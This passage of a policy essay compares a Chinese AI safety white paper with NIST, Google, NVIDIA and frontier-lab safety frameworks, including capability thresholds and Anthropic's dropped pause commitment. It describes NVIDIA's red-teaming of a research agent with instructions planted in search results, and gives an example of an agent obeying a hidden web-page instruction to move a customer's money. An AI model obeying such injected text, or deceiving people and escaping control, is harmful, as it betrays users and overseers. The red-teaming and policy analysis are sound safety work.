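The white paper looks fairly similar to Western deployment frameworks, which explain how to run an AI service safely. It has very little in common with the frontier safety policies that large Western developers write about their own models, which describe when a model has become too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards.

### Frameworks for running a service

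The US standards institute NIST published its *Generative AI Profile* in July 2024, three weeks after the white paper. The profile is a voluntary supplement to NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. It lists twelve risks and about 200 actions for dealing with them. The white paper also covers most of these risks, including invented facts, leaks of personal data, hateful content and bias, but it doesn't mention some of the others, such as copyright infringement, the environmental impact of large models, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

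Google's *Secure AI Framework*, first released in 2023, is narrower. It covers security in the usual English sense, including poisoned training data, stolen models, malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, and agents that take unwanted actions. Google also provides a map showing whether the model's developer or the company using the model can control each risk. A hospital that rents a model needs this kind of guidance because it can't inspect the original training data.

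*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework for agents, defines safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes, whether an accident or an attacker causes them. It defines security as protecting the system from attackers. Security failures often cause safety failures. For example, an agent that obeys a hidden instruction on a web page and transfers a customer's money has failed at both, while one that invents the figures in a medical report has failed only at safety.

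The white paper would put the invented figures under reliability, so Chinese and American engineers could run the same test and classify the result differently. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Ghosh and colleagues separate the two words but then use them interchangeably for the rest of their paper, since either kind of failure can hurt the user. Their usage is therefore close to the Chinese *anquan*.

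| Framework | Risks covered | Tests | Who checks | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, as summarised by AntTech | Harm to data, models, systems, content, cognition and ethics; unreliable answers; weak human control | Mostly tests of content | Not specified | Number of adopters and one unclear capacity figure |
| NIST | Twelve risks, from invented facts to help with weapons | Testing before launch and red teaming | Outside assessors, or staff who did not build the system | Guidance only |
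| Google | Attacks, leaks and unwanted actions by agents | Red teaming and a self-assessment questionnaire | Mainly the organisation itself | Guidance only |
| NVIDIA | Harmful content, attacks, and failures that spread through an agent | Attacks at several points inside the agent, repeated after changes | The developer, using AI judges and some human review | Success rates, judge errors and records of individual runs |

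None of the four frameworks sets a general pass mark, but Chinese deployers can find one in TC260's official requirements.

### NVIDIA's test of its own agent

NVIDIA's case study concerns AI-Q, a research assistant that searches documents and the web, then drafts and revises a report. If a tester plants a malicious document and the report is unaffected, the tester can't tell whether the model resisted the attack or the search never found the document. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting malicious text directly into the search results and checking the draft at three stages. They also tested harmful requests from users. In all, they ran 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and repeated every attack five times.

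They scored each attack from 0 for failure to 1 for complete success. The average for attacks hidden in search results fell from 0.38 in the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, so revising the draft undid much of their effect. The average for harmful requests from users barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.44. A deployer of a similar assistant therefore can't rely on revision to counter a malicious user, and needs to check both the request and the finished report.

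The team then told the model not to add links or phrases unrelated to the topic. This roughly halved the average score for a small group of attacks that had worked well, but every kind of attack in the group still succeeded at least once.

A second experiment used 2,200 harmful requests disguised as scientific questions. Extra instructions and a small guard model cut the attacks' success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%. The guard model came from Alibaba's Qwen team, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek generated the attacks. Chinese and Western engineers evidently use some of the same tools, despite any differences between their governments' rules.

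The figures have limits. In the first experiment, the AI judge's score exactly matched the human label on only 76.8% of 99 sampled reports, although it was within half a point on 98%. Ghosh and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness in the second experiment as minimal but give no number, so a deployer can't tell how many legitimate questions the defences would interfere with. AI-Q follows fixed steps and its tools can only search, so it is a poor guide to agents that spend money.

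NVIDIA tested its own product, working with co-authors from the security company Lakera AI and using Lakera's proprietary attack software. It had a commercial interest similar to Ant Group's, but the team released records of 10,796 runs, so outsiders can regrade the answers and look for mistakes. AntTech's three cases come with no comparable records.

NVIDIA's framework is also more specific about human control. It recommends requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions, providing ways to stop or undo a task, and keeping records that are hard to alter. It lists overloaded reviewers as a hazard. If a bank sends thousands of flagged payments to one employee, a human is formally in charge but will probably approve most of them without looking closely.

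### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

A frontier safety policy starts from what a model can do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer names dangerous abilities in advance, tests for them, and plans safeguards for each level of ability. The level that triggers stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold.

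The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models past this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain filters on their use, vet users who need exemptions, and pay outsiders to find ways around the filters. It also plans to protect these models from theft, because a thief could run them without any filters.

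This kind of threshold has affected at least one release. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's policy includes sharing information with the authorities when a model reaches a critical level.

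AntTech's summary of the white paper includes no equivalent of the capability thresholds in Western frameworks. The content tests it describes measure how a service answers, while a capability threshold concerns what the model could do for someone who gets past its defences. For example, a chatbot could meet TC260's requirement on refusals by refusing 95% of forbidden questions, but that result wouldn't show whether its answers to the other 5% were useless or explained how to make a weapon.

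Other Chinese organisations have since adopted the idea. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapt that framework to models that anyone can download. They argue for more cautious triggers for these models, because a developer cannot recall a model after its release or watch how people use it. Concordia AI wrote this version with Z.AI, formerly Zhipu.

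Publishing a safety framework doesn't show that a company follows it, and some companies haven't published one. Twenty companies promised to do so at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, but Zhang and colleagues found that eight had not, including all three Chinese signatories they name. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

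### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company removed that commitment in version 3.0. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on leading models.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research on the scale its policy describes, and no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic would delay until it matched them.

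This leaves out the case where a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when commercial pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but any company can do that without a policy.

The change had some precedent in the industry. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

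GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about these constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the revision to excuse weakening their own commitments. Zhang and colleagues quote a more critical view from the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which risk rises gradually without ever triggering a firm response.

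Legislators have started to require such policies. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own policy, but the company still has a lot of say over what it contains.

The white paper lacks thresholds, but the best-known Western policy no longer includes an unconditional promise to stop when a model crosses one. The Western policy's remaining advantage is that outsiders can see which abilities the company considers dangerous, and can complain when the company changes its response to them.

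### Does the white paper leave out the gravest risks?

The white paper is easy to criticize for its choice of risks. AntTech names data leaks, hallucination, value alignment, and weaknesses in models and hardware, but doesn't mention weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks, or models that deceive people and escape control.

These ideas were already circulating in China. TC260 had mentioned several of them in February 2024, and Concordia AI reports that ministers from more than 30 countries discussed AI safety "bottom lines" at the conference where the white paper appeared. That December, *Large Language Model Safety*, a survey by Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024), treated misuse for weapons and the risks of autonomous AI as major topics. Two of the survey's author affiliations were financial technology companies, so an interest in finance did not prevent coverage of these risks.

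The white paper was mainly for deployers. A hospital cannot realistically find out whether its rented model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a wrong dose or a leaked patient record is a more immediate concern. The co-authors also evidently knew that the tests of 2024 would not be enough, since AntTech names complex agents and artificial general intelligence as future challenges.

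This defends the advice for banks and hospitals well, but the document as a whole less well. NIST also wrote for organisations that use AI, and still included weapons in its list. Ant Group, which co-wrote the white paper, develops its own large models, so it at least needed guidance for developers.

The distinction between developer and deployer is also not always clear. Tse and colleagues warn that even ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model to its own records could therefore undo some of the developer's safety work. It would have to test the changed model to find out which of the original safeguards still worked, though it wouldn't need a full weapons laboratory to do so.

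AntTech's one-page account of the white paper names general intelligence as a future challenge but sets out no plan for it. It also gives developers no way to decide when a model has become too dangerous to release, though the full white paper may discuss such dangers in more detail. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom are at Tsinghua, now recommend that Chinese regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety policies.

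### Outside checks

The white paper's governance proposal, as AntTech summarises it, does not name an independent checker. Western developers have made more detailed arrangements, though the companies control parts of them.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy ultimately decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, although the board and Anthropic's oversight trust must also approve some reports. The company calls the arrangement an experiment.

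Outside evaluators also test some models before release. METR and Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, have done this for OpenAI, which reports some of their findings in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Such tests can catch problems that the company's staff missed, but the evaluators depend on the company for access.

Anthropic has also promised to commission a third-party review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers only procedure, so the company could pass it and still have misjudged how dangerous a model is. The policy is voluntary, and the promise of a review is not evidence that the company has complied.

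China requires most public chatbots to undergo a security assessment, which these outside evaluators have no power to impose. But providers can run much of the testing themselves, and the public sees few of the results.

Neither system does much for the customer of a particular bank or hospital. METR can examine a developer's model without seeing the bank's reference documents, its payment limits or the employee who is supposed to intervene. The deployer still has to arrange a test of the finished service and decide whether to publish the result.
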